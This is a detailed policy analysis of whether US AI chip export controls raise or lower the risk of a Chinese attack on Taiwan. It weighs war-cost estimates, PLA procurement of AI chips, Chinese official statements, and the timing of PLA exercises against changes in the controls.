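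McKinney answers Sacks well on capture, because a small deterrent can be worth having even if it would not be decisive by itself. But a threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs deters Beijing only if it wants them to keep working. If Beijing's aim were to deny chips to the United States, Taiwan would serve that aim by destroying the fabs. Hitting SMIC's fabs would still hurt China in that case, though it would also invite heavy retaliation.

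### What a war or blockade would cost

The most detailed public estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in January 2024 and again in February 2026. The table also includes an older estimate by RAND for a year of severe war. All figures are changes in GDP.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
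| RAND, 2016 | Severe US-China war | No figure | −25 to −35% | −5 to −10% |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | US-China war | −10.2% | −16.7% | −6.7% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | US-China war | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Year-long blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |

Bloomberg estimates that the world would lose about $10.6 trillion in the first year of its 2026 war scenario. It estimates the shortage of chips, assumes that industries using them cut output in proportion, and traces the effect on their suppliers. It also adds the effects of a financial panic and of lost trade, which it models as tariffs and damaged shipping. The scenario assumes that fighting stays within the Asia-Pacific, neither power strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons, so a real war could be far worse. Stockpiles could make the chip shortage milder,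 but the global loss would exceed 15 per cent if every industry that depends on chips stopped.

China's estimated loss from a war fell by more than five points between the two studies, probably in large part because an assumption changed. The 2024 study assumed a war would take Chinese, Japanese and South Korean chip production off the market, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. The later study assumes China would keep its own chips. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well China's fabs could supply its factories in wartime, which has not been tested.

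Bloomberg attributes the losses from a blockade largely to chips and to a lesser extent to trade tensions, but it does not divide China's loss between chips, trade and finance. Its milder scenarios allow a rough estimate. In one, heightened tensions bring US-China tariffs of 25 per cent and allied tariffs of 5 per cent, which cost China 0.6 per cent of GDP. In the blockade, those tariffs rise to 50 and 25 per cent, two and five times as high. If the damage rises in proportion, trade accounts for between 1.2 and 3 points of China's 8.9-point loss. Chips and financial panic would then account for the other roughly 6 to 8 points, with chips probably the larger part.

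Even this rough method fails for the war scenario, in which trade between China and the United States stops completely and fighting damages ports. For each industry, the model counts only the larger of the chip shortage and the lost trade. Lost trade must account for more of China's loss than in a blockade, because war reduces trade far more and China's own chips ease the shortage.

AI chips contribute very little to any of these figures for China. The modelled damage comes from factories that cannot finish phones, cars and machinery because they lack a component. The chip controls do not restrict most of those components, though the foundry rules of November 2026 may.

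## Whether the controls weaken the forces that would attack

Beijing has to judge whether the PLA could win a war and how much the war would harm China. If the chip controls slow the PLA's use of AI, they may lower its chance of taking Taiwan and delay the point when its commanders feel ready. This is the main argument that the controls make war less likely. The US government has made a version of it since October 2022, when BIS announced the first rules and said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons and to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics.

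### The case that controls buy time

Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose researchers study the PLA's published tenders. In April 2026, when Congress was about to discuss tighter controls, McFaul and Bresnick argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that American computing power helps the PLA in two ways. PLA units try to buy American chips, and they buy AI models that Chinese companies trained on such chips. Because companies such as DeepSeek, rather than the government, build China's best models, McFaul and Bresnick expect that slowing these companies will "ultimately also hamper the PLA's use and adoption of advanced AI capabilities".

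The PLA's planners expect warfare to become "intelligentized", with AI in every part of the force. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes their core concept, which is to combine data from many sensors, use AI to find the weak points in an enemy's forces, and strike those points. Officers who believe AI is this important should also believe that a shortage of computing power hurts their chances of winning. That belief could deter an attack even if the shortage did little real harm.

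Bresnick also co-wrote the 2025 article arguing that the controls had weakened Taiwan's silicon shield. The two positions are compatible, since the controls could make an attack less likely to succeed while leaving China with less to lose from trying.

### What PLA units try to buy

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to pick out and translate the documents, then read a large subset. Many of the requests were for tools to counter American strengths, especially at sea. PLA units wanted software to track objects in sonar data and to predict underwater temperatures, which affect how sonar works. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for deepfake tools and for software to advise commanders on targets. The PLA is particularly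 interested in such advice because it doubts the judgement of its own officers.

These tenders are weak evidence of what the PLA has. They leave out classified projects, and none was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, so a large number were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which products worked or whether any unit adopted them.

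The business-data company WireScreen searched over 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for AI chips. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that more than 540 of the records named a particular processor. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These counts probably include some requests from before Washington restricted the chips, since the records begin in 2019.

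Individual requests were often small. In January 2025 the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, announced plans to buy one server with eight H100s, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. That May a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run password-cracking software. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 servers, which the National University of Defense Technology ordered for about $55 million.

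WireScreen concludes that the controls caused shortages and failed tenders but did not cut the PLA off from American chips. However, The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cautions that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. Contracts are somewhat better evidence than requests. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US research group, counts at least 56 restricted American chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS believes these buyers used their academic status to obscure ties to the military and intelligence services.

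That works out at about $30,000 a chip. At the same price, the defence university's $55 million, if all spent on chips, would have bought about 1,800. That many chips would provide less than 0.1 per cent of China's estimated AI compute. Classified orders could be far larger, but there is no sign in the open records that the PLA is trying to build a giant AI cluster of its own.

### Which military tasks need many AI chips

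Training a large AI model takes far more chips than running one. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. One eight-chip server could therefore run four copies of the model.

The table below gives rough judgements, since nobody has published the PLA's actual requirements.

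| Task | AI chips needed | Part in an attack on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading AI model | Tens of thousands | Indirect, through tools that use the model |
| Simulating weapons and large battles | Dozens to thousands | Better designs and plans, often years later |
| Searching sonar and satellite data | Dozens to thousands | Finding American ships and submarines |
| Running software that advises commanders | A few to several hundred | Faster planning and targeting |
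| Guiding missiles and most drones | None, only small onboard processors | Central to strikes |
| Stopping ships bound for Taiwan | None | Central to a blockade |
| Carrying, landing and supplying troops | None | Essential for an invasion |

The PLA's known uses of AI are mostly modest. The Department of War's latest annual report on Chinese forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), covers 2024. It lists Chinese investment in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and propaganda. But the AI features Chinese arms makers advertised were either promised for the future or limited to helping with narrow tasks. Operators generally still had to program fixed targets into an unmanned system, steer it remotely or give it extensive instructions. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to scout networks and to help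 trick people into giving them access.

The Pentagon also found that limited access to high-performance AI chips was constraining China's AI sector. Yet it judged that the PLA was making steady progress towards its goal of being able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. If both findings are right, the shortage of chips was not the PLA's main obstacle.

### What limits an invasion

An invasion depends heavily on sea transport. The PLA's landing ships can carry only part of the force it would need, so it also trains with civilian ferries. China launched a new type of amphibious assault ship in December 2024, and building more does not require AI chips. The Pentagon expects Chinese missile and air strikes to be effective up to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, and most of those weapons do not need the controlled chips either.

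Spending on such weapons has kept growing since the controls began. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China has spent more than the United States on military equipment every year since 2022, including $158 billion against $152 billion in 2024 (La Nouvelle Tribune, *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements*, 2026). Other researchers dispute the method, which adjusts for lower Chinese prices, and the United States still spends far more on its armed forces overall.

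The PLA's leadership is a more serious weakness. The PLA has not fought a war for decades, and anti-corruption purges have left only two active members on the Central Military Commission, which used to have seven, according to Mediafax's *SUA estimează că o invazie chineză în Taiwan este puțin probabilă*. In an analysis for the Asia Society, summarised by World Journal, the retired US Army officer David Finkelstein gives six possible reasons why Beijing has not attacked. They include doubts about how the PLA would perform in combat and the prospect of American intervention, but not a lack of AI or computing power.

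AI might still help with some of these weaknesses. Advisory software could partly make up for commanders' inexperience, and simulated battles could give them practice. Neither necessarily needs so many chips that the controls would be a serious obstacle. Submarine detection is probably where the controls could matter most, because American submarines would threaten the landing fleet and finding them requires processing huge amounts of data. The PLA tenders for ocean monitoring included requests for storage and computing power. But better processing is of limited use without enough underwater sensors, aircraft and ships to collect the data and attack any submarines found.

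### Whether the PLA gets chips before everyone else

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the known figures. Huawei's expected output for 2026 has nearly 500 times the computing power that the defence university could have bought with its $55 million. If the PLA gets Huawei's chips first, the shortage caused by the controls will fall mostly on civilian companies.

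It is unclear how much priority the PLA gets for chips. If its units could requisition them, they would have little reason to use the one-employee shell companies that WireScreen found among the suppliers, and their tenders should not fail for lack of stock. Some units also asked for Nvidia processors inside Chinese-brand servers, perhaps because they preferred Nvidia's chips but had to appear to buy Chinese. But these difficulties might disappear in a crisis, when Beijing could order civilian data centres to work for the military.

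A chip shortage at civilian companies can also affect the PLA, which relies on their products. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. The PLA's logistics force agreed to buy about $2.8 million of computing time from Paratera, a commercial provider. This arrangement lets it use controlled chips without owning them. CSET found 1,560 suppliers across 2,857 contract awards for AI-related military purchases in 2023 and 2024, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. State-owned companies led, but CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* concludes that newer civilian vendors played a substantial part.

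So the controls probably do affect the PLA through civilian companies, but much of the effect is lost along the way. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be useful for translation or planning. Chinese companies have also learnt to do more with weaker hardware. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained a competitive model on Nvidia's less powerful H20s.

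### How long the delay might be

Nobody has measured how much the controls have delayed the PLA, but a rough estimate is possible for language models. Chinese civilian models lag behind American ones, and the controls may account for about three months of that lag. A PLA unit that uses the Chinese models has the same lag. Three months is short compared with the years that armed forces often need to test new systems and train people to use them.

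The delay could be longer in cyber operations, where the best Chinese models were well behind American ones in 2026. This matters for Taiwan because the Pentagon expects China to attack American military networks and logistics early in a conflict. The delay could also grow if the most powerful models become much more useful in war and China lacks the compute to train or run them.

Even a long delay in AI would postpone an attack only if the PLA's other preparations were finished before the AI was ready. Suppose, with invented dates, that the PLA will have the AI systems it wants in 2029, enough landing ships in 2030 and a reliable high command in 2031. A one-year delay in AI would still leave the PLA ready in 2031, while a three-year delay would postpone readiness by one year, to 2032.

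A weaker PLA also deters Beijing only if Beijing does not expect the PLA to fall further behind. As in the worked example, even a small expected drop in the PLA's chance of success could make attacking now better than attacking later. American forces are adopting AI too. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced a platform to give millions of its personnel access to commercial models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). If Chinese planners expect the controls to widen the military gap every year, the controls could give them a reason to attack sooner. They have more reason to wait if they think the PLA will eventually catch up.

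Any time gained through the controls helps deterrence only if Taiwan and the United States use it to strengthen the island's defences, for example if Washington delivers the arms package it has delayed.

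## What Chinese leaders and analysts say

Chinese leaders have often stated the conditions under which they would use force over Taiwan, and they often complain about American technology controls, but they almost never connect the two. Their public statements are imperfect evidence of what they think, because officials write them to influence Taipei and Washington, and few outsiders can check them by talking to the people who would decide on a war.

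### The three conditions in the Anti-Secession Law

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the *Anti-Secession Law* in 2005, while Chen Shui-bian was president of Taiwan. Chen had angered Beijing by declaring that there was one country on each side of the strait. Article 8 gives three conditions for using "non-peaceful means", any one of which is enough.

The first condition is that "secessionist forces" have separated Taiwan from China in fact, "under any name or by any means". A declaration of independence would plainly count, and a new constitution might. The second is that "major incidents" occur that would lead to secession. The law does not define these, so foreign troops on the island or recognition by a large country could qualify if Beijing wanted them to. The third is that the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted", which Beijing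 could announce even if nothing had happened in Taiwan.

An American chip rule could not meet either of the first two conditions. It could affect the third indirectly, if Chinese leaders decided that a lasting American lead in AI would let Washington keep Taiwan separate permanently. Nothing in the law's text supports that reading, and it mentions technology only in Article 6, as one of the fields in which Beijing promises to encourage exchanges with Taiwan.

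The law gives Chinese leaders a justification for using force but does not oblige them to use it. In the official English translation, the state "shall employ" non-peaceful means, but the Chinese word translated as "shall", 得, normally means "may". The State Council and the Central Military Commission make the decision and then report it to the legislature's standing committee.

Beijing has not added a condition about technology to its stated conditions for using force since the chip controls began. In April 2025 the state newspaper China Daily answered a question about when China would use force by repeating Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law. Beijing also cited the law in June 2024 in new guidelines for punishing leaders and advocates of Taiwan independence, according to CSIS's *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*.

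### The white paper of August 2022

China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office issued the white paper *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* in 2022, a week after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The paper describes peaceful unification as China's first choice and force as a "last resort" against separatists or foreign powers that cross China's red lines, which it does not list.

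The white paper does not mention chips, although TSMC was already Taiwan's best-known company. The two offices promise Taiwan "smoother industrial and supply chains" after unification, and assure other countries that their economic interests on the island would not suffer. That assurance, which might comfort foreign buyers of Taiwanese chips, applies only to peaceful unification. The omission shows that Beijing could make its whole case for unification without chips. The white paper came out two months before the first chip controls, so it can't show how Beijing reacted to them.

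One passage suggests how chip controls and Taiwan might be connected. The offices accuse some Americans of using Taiwan to hold back China's development, and present unification as the only way "to foil the attempts of external forces to contain China". A Chinese leader who saw the chip controls and American support for Taiwan as parts of one campaign might take each new control as a sign that unification was becoming more urgent. But the offices complain about arms sales, official visits and bills in Congress, and do not mention export controls.

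The offices expect China's growing economic, technological and military strength to make the Taiwan question easier to settle. They point out that mainland China's economy was about 7 times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 and 22 times in 2021. A government that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait. Because technology is one of the strengths they are counting on, effective export controls would weaken part of the case for waiting. The offices also write that the two sides should not pass their political differences down "from one generation to the next". This means Beijing does not intend to wait indefinitely, but the offices set no date.

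In its September 2026 article on the AI race, CFR argues that the competition has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before large language models existed. It adds that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule in his lifetime. Xi turned 73 in 2026, and if that is his aim, his age may shorten Beijing's timeline more than anything in the chip industry does.

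### Xi's warnings to Trump

In a June 2025 phone call, Xi warned Trump not to let separatists in Taiwan drag China and the United States into conflict. In another call that November, Xi described Taiwan's return to China as an integral part of the post-World War II international order.

Xi was blunter when he met Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026. He said the two countries would have "clashes and even conflicts" if the United States handled Taiwan badly, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also called Taiwan independence and peace in the strait "as irreconcilable as fire and water". Adam Ni, editor of a newsletter on China, told the news agency AFP that such language is fairly common in Chinese foreign policy but unusual from Xi himself (Vanguard, *Taiwan*, 2026). Ada Derana's *Xi warns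 Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could lead to conflict* (2026) describes the warning as stark but not unprecedented, which seems right given the call of June 2025.

Beijing meant Xi's warning to Trump about Taiwan to have a public effect. It released the remarks before the meeting had ended, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Xi’s threat to Trump cements Taiwan as top risk to US-China ties*. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University and used to advise China's Foreign Ministry, said Xi spoke so directly to get Washington to stop selling arms to Taiwan and to declare that it opposes independence. Neither demand concerns chips. Some analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Fire and water’: Xi warns Taiwan issue could rupture China-US ties* thought Beijing wanted to prevent trade and technology from displacing Taiwan on the agenda.

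When Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, Xi discussed AI and Taiwan separately, according to the remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On AI, he said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which is probably a mild complaint about the export controls. On Taiwan, he asked the United States to oppose independence, a stronger position than not supporting it. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes this as Xi's first public call for Trump to change the American position and reports that China had asked for the same thing privately in 2025.

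They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips. Xi could easily have connected the rule with Taiwan, but Xinhua's account, *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026), does not mention chips. It reports that he urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. According to Outlook India, he also called for more coordination on AI safety.

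Whatever Beijing thinks privately, it has good reasons not to link chip controls to Taiwan in public. If Xi linked them, he would invite Trump to offer chip licences in return for concessions on Taiwan, which would imply that China's sovereignty was negotiable. If Beijing were considering force because of chips, it would also gain nothing by saying so, since Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law would give it no legal cover.

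Officials' silence about chips should therefore change an outsider's opinion only a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider sees a 20 per cent chance that chips weigh heavily in Beijing's thinking about force. If officials would stay silent in 70 per cent of cases where this was true and 95 per cent where it was false, their silence should lower that estimate only to about 16 per cent.

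### What officials say about the controls

Xi made his best-known complaint in March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, when he told members of China's national advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China’s Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, note that Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned that there would "surely" be conflict if Washington did not change course.

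Xi was speaking to people from private industry, and he urged them to innovate and rely less on foreign suppliers, according to Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China*. He was using containment as a reason to build Chinese technology. The speech also came when the economy was doing badly, which gave him an obvious reason to blame foreigners for China's difficulties.

Xi Jinping came closest to giving technology the same status as Taiwan when he met President Biden in Lima in November 2024. He named four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development. Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of violating that right by restricting technology. But Beijing would not go to war over criticism of its human rights record, so calling something a red line is not in itself a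 threat of force.

The Commerce Ministry responds to individual rules in more routine language. When Washington withdrew special authorisations from the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix in August 2025, the ministry accused it of "selfishness" (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Revocation of Validated End-User Authorization*). When Washington blacklisted more Chinese companies two weeks later, the ministry complained of "bullying" and an overstretched idea of national security (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*). In June 2026 it urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*.

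The ministry responded more sharply to the rule of November 2026. It said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The white paper on Taiwan also lists these three interests together, but the phrase is a stock formula, and the ministry used it here alongside a request for talks. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Neither ministry mentioned Taiwan in its published remarks on the rule.

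Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything "other than maybe Taiwan", according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). This is consistent with the statements, in which the controls and Taiwan are serious but separate grievances. Beijing threatens force over Taiwan, but its response to the controls is to threaten trade measures and promise to make its own chips.

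In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. The proposals discussed Taiwan separately and gave no date for unification. A five-year programme to replace foreign technology suggests that Chinese leaders expect to have five years to carry it out, but a government preparing for wartime sanctions would also want to replace foreign technology.

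### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

The clearest Chinese statement connecting chips with force came from Chen Wenling, then chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group that China's top economic planning agency oversees. In a speech at Renmin University in Beijing in late May 2022, she said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and "must seize TSMC" (The Japan Times, 2022). She described TSMC as a company that had originally belonged to China, according to eeNews Europe.

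Chen's proposal was conditional on sanctions like those against Russia. Western governments had just frozen much of Russia's foreign reserves and cut its main banks off from international payments. The chip controls that Washington introduced in October 2022, and everything it has added since, fall far short of this. Chen was also speaking about sanctions imposed before a Chinese attack. Western governments talk about imposing them after one, when her proposal would no longer add a reason to attack.

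She did give one reason for haste that resembles the closing window. She complained that TSMC was hurrying to build six factories in the United States, and said China must not let the transfer succeed completely. However, she wanted TSMC for China's own supply chain, and she did not explain how the factories would run after an invasion. eeNews Europe suggests that she may have been answering *Broken Nest*, in which McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories. She opened the speech by calling for less hostility between China and the United States, according to Slashdot's *China 'Must Seize TSMC' If the US Were To Impose Sanctions*, a detail most foreign coverage left out.

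Guancha, a nationalist news site, published the speech, so the authorities at least tolerated it. No senior official appears to have publicly endorsed it. Chen is more than a private commentator because the institute is linked to the planning agency. But economists at such institutes do not speak for the party leadership, and some make bold proposals to get attention.

In February 2025 Zhu Fenglian, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Taiwan's government of wanting to hand the island's chip industry to the United States in return for political support. She said people in Taiwan worried that TSMC would become an American company. She seems to have been addressing Taiwanese voters who dislike the company's move to Arizona. Her remarks show that Beijing would like the fabs to stay in Taiwan, but she did not threaten force to keep them there.

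### Whether a US lead in AI would be decisive

Under the closing-window theory, fear of American AI gives China a reason to attack. At an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, Xi called on China to recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, and named high-end chips and basic software as technologies it had to master. He also wanted China's AI development to concentrate on practical applications. He did not describe AI as a race that one country could win permanently.

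Some of China's leading developers have been gloomier. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He said that American companies had far more compute and could spend more of it on research. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, told the same audience that the gap with the United States might be widening. Both men were talking about commercial and scientific competition, and neither said that coming second would endanger China, though officials who heard them might have wider worries.

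Academics quoted in state media are, predictably, more optimistic. After the November 2026 rule, Global Times reported that Chinese experts did not expect it to stop China's steady progress in AI. One of them, Chen Hong of East China Normal University, blamed the rule on political pressure and rivalry between departments in Washington. If Chinese leaders share his view, they may expect the controls to change again when American politics changes.

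A 2023 Chinese article, translated by CSIS, recommends that China respond to the "technology war" by economic means, using its power as the world's largest chip market and building an independent production chain at home. It also recommends that China seek cooperation while fighting back.

### Whether time is on China's side

Xi told senior officials in January 2021 that "time and momentum" were on China's side. He was comparing China's rise with disorder in the West, not speaking specifically about Taiwan. The white paper expresses the same confidence about Taiwan. Both came before the October 2022 export controls. The party also has a strong interest in sounding confident, since admitting that time was running out would alarm Chinese citizens and encourage Taiwan to keep resisting unification.

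Chinese commentators disagreed about using force against Taiwan even before the controls. Qiao Liang, a nationalist retired air force general, argued in 2020 that the losses from taking the island by force would be too great for the time being. He thought national rejuvenation mattered more than unification and that the Taiwan question depended on the larger contest with the United States. His argument is a reason for China to build up its strength first. Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, said in January 2022 that China would very probably move towards forcible unification by 2027. He was predicting what the leadership would do, and he based the date on the PLA's centenary, not on the chip industry.

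Accounts of Xi's private conversations are rarer and may be more informative, though they reach the public through foreigners. In April 2023 he told Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, that Washington was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan, according to press reports the following year. He reportedly said that he would not take the bait, because a war with the United States would destroy much of what China had achieved. At a meeting with Biden near San Francisco that November, he denied having any plan for military action in 2027 or 2035 but said that the two sides would have to move towards resolving the question at some point, according to an American official. Xi would have reason to say these things even if he were planning an attack. Still, both conversations took place after the first chip controls, and the accounts contain no sign that the controls had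 given him a deadline.

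## What China has done since 2022

Chinese officials may have tactical reasons for not linking chips to Taiwan in public, so China's actions are a useful check on their statements. There is little sign that China increased military activity around Taiwan after Washington tightened the controls, as one might expect it to do if the controls had made it more willing to use force. China has mostly responded to new controls by restricting its own mineral exports, often within days. It has held its large exercises after events in Taiwan's politics or in Taiwan's relations with the United States.

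### Sixty days after each change in the controls

The table lists the main changes in the controls and what China did in the sixty days after each one. It includes two occasions when Washington loosened the rules.

| Date | Change in the controls | Military activity around Taiwan | Chinese trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First US package | No large exercise | None of note |
| 30 June 2023 | Dutch rules on chipmaking machines | One-day drill on 19 August | Licences for gallium and germanium, announced 3 July |
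| 17 October 2023 | Second US package | No large exercise | Licences for graphite, announced 20 October |
| 2 December 2024 | Third US package | Unannounced deployment of about 90 ships; 248 flights across the median line in January | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, 3 December |
| Mid-January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and foundry rule | No large exercise | Licences for five metals on 4 February, in reply to US tariffs |
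| 9 April 2025 | Washington tells Nvidia the H20 needs a licence | No large exercise | Slow approval of rare-earth exports, under rules issued on 4 April |
| Mid-July 2025 | Loosening: H20 sales may resume | No large exercise | Regulators question Nvidia about the H20's security |
| 29 September 2025 | US blacklist extended to subsidiaries | No large exercise; 318 aircraft in October, that year's lowest month | Sweeping rare-earth controls, 9 October |
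| 8 December 2025 | Loosening: Trump allows H200 sales | Justice Mission 2025, 29–30 December | Customs officials stop H200s in January |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on renting chips | About four aircraft a day that week; none on 28 November | Minerals ban stays suspended, 24 November |

The last row covers only two weeks, and China could still respond more strongly.

Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense publishes the aircraft counts daily. It gives one count for all Chinese military aircraft detected near Taiwan and another for those that enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ), which extends well beyond its airspace. In practice the zone ends at the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the strait. In *Taiwan ADIZ Violations Database*, Lewis and Brown consider the trends real but warn that the ministry does not publish everything it sees.

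The yearly totals don't follow the controls either. ASPI's *China's military coercion of Taiwan* gives 1,738 aircraft in the zone in 2022 and 1,703 in 2023, so there was no increase in the first full year of the controls. The number then rose by 81 per cent to 3,075 in 2024, according to CSIS's *China Escalates Cross-Strait Military Activity Under Taiwan President William Lai*, though ASPI gives 3,615 for that year. The increase began in May 2024, when Lai, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, became president.

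Part of the increase came from aircraft flying closer to Taiwan. The ministry detected 4,711 aircraft of all kinds near the island in 2023 and only about 5,100 in 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024*. But far more of them crossed the median line in 2024.

PLA activity near Taiwan had already been much higher for seven months when Washington issued the third package, so the high level in January 2025 does not show that China was responding to it. Air University's *Less Politics, More Military* counts 248 crossings of the median line that month, compared with 72 a year earlier. Air University, which trains US Air Force officers, warns against reading every change as a reaction to politics, because routine PLA operations near Taiwan have become important in themselves.

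In the first eleven months of 2026 there were 2,558 flights, about half as many as in the same period of 2025. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that every month through October had fewer flights than the same month of 2025. November also had fewer. But the navy still kept between five and nine vessels near Taiwan on most days, and the number of coastguard and other government ships rose sharply from June.

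### What came before the large exercises

The next table is organized by exercise. For each one, the fourth column gives the number of days since the most recent tightening before it in the first table. The reasons in the last column are paraphrased.

| Exercise | Scale | What had just happened | Days since controls tightened | Reason Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, unnamed | Nearly 450 aircraft in the ADIZ that month; missiles over the island | Nancy Pelosi had left Taiwan a day earlier | No chip controls yet | To deter US escalation over Taiwan and warn separatists |
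| Joint Sword, April 2023 | 259 aircraft in the ADIZ that month | President Tsai Ing-wen had met the US House speaker in California 3 days earlier | 183 | To warn separatists against working with foreign forces |
| Drill of 19 August 2023 | One day | Lai, then vice-president, had returned from stopovers in the US a day earlier | 50 | To warn separatists against working with foreign forces |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | 46 naval ships over two days | Lai's inauguration speech, 3 days earlier | 219 | To punish separatist acts and warn against foreign interference |
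| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | 153 aircraft in one day | Lai's National Day speech, 4 days earlier | 363 | To warn separatists |
| December 2024, unannounced | About 90 ships | Lai had returned from a Pacific tour with stops in Hawaii and Guam 3 days earlier | 7 | None, as Beijing announced no exercise |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | 135 aircraft and 38 naval ships | Lai had called China a "foreign hostile force" 19 days earlier | 76 | To warn separatists |
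| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | Seven announced zones around the island | Washington had approved a record $11.1 billion arms sale 11 days earlier | 91 | To warn separatists and outside forces |
| November 2026, unannounced | More than 100 ships | No obvious trigger; a regional summit and Taiwan's local elections were approaching | 399 | Said its aircraft carrier was on routine training aimed at no country |

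Eight of the nine exercises came within three weeks of a visit, stopover, speech or arms sale, and Beijing never gave chips as a reason for an exercise. The monthly totals for August 2022 and April 2023 come from TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*, and most of the later figures come from Lin, Hart and colleagues' *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (2026).

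Smaller surges have followed the same kinds of event. CSIS's *2022 in ADIZ Violations* highlights three days. On 23 January, 39 aircraft entered the zone after members of Congress proposed an act to arm Taiwan. On 5 August, 49 entered after Pelosi's visit. On 25 December, 47 entered, apparently in response to a US defence act with several provisions supporting Taiwan. The act also barred US agencies from buying electronics containing chips from SMIC and two other Chinese companies, starting in 2027. Beijing complained about American support for Taiwan and not about the chip clause, but from the dates alone, the flights could have been a response to either.

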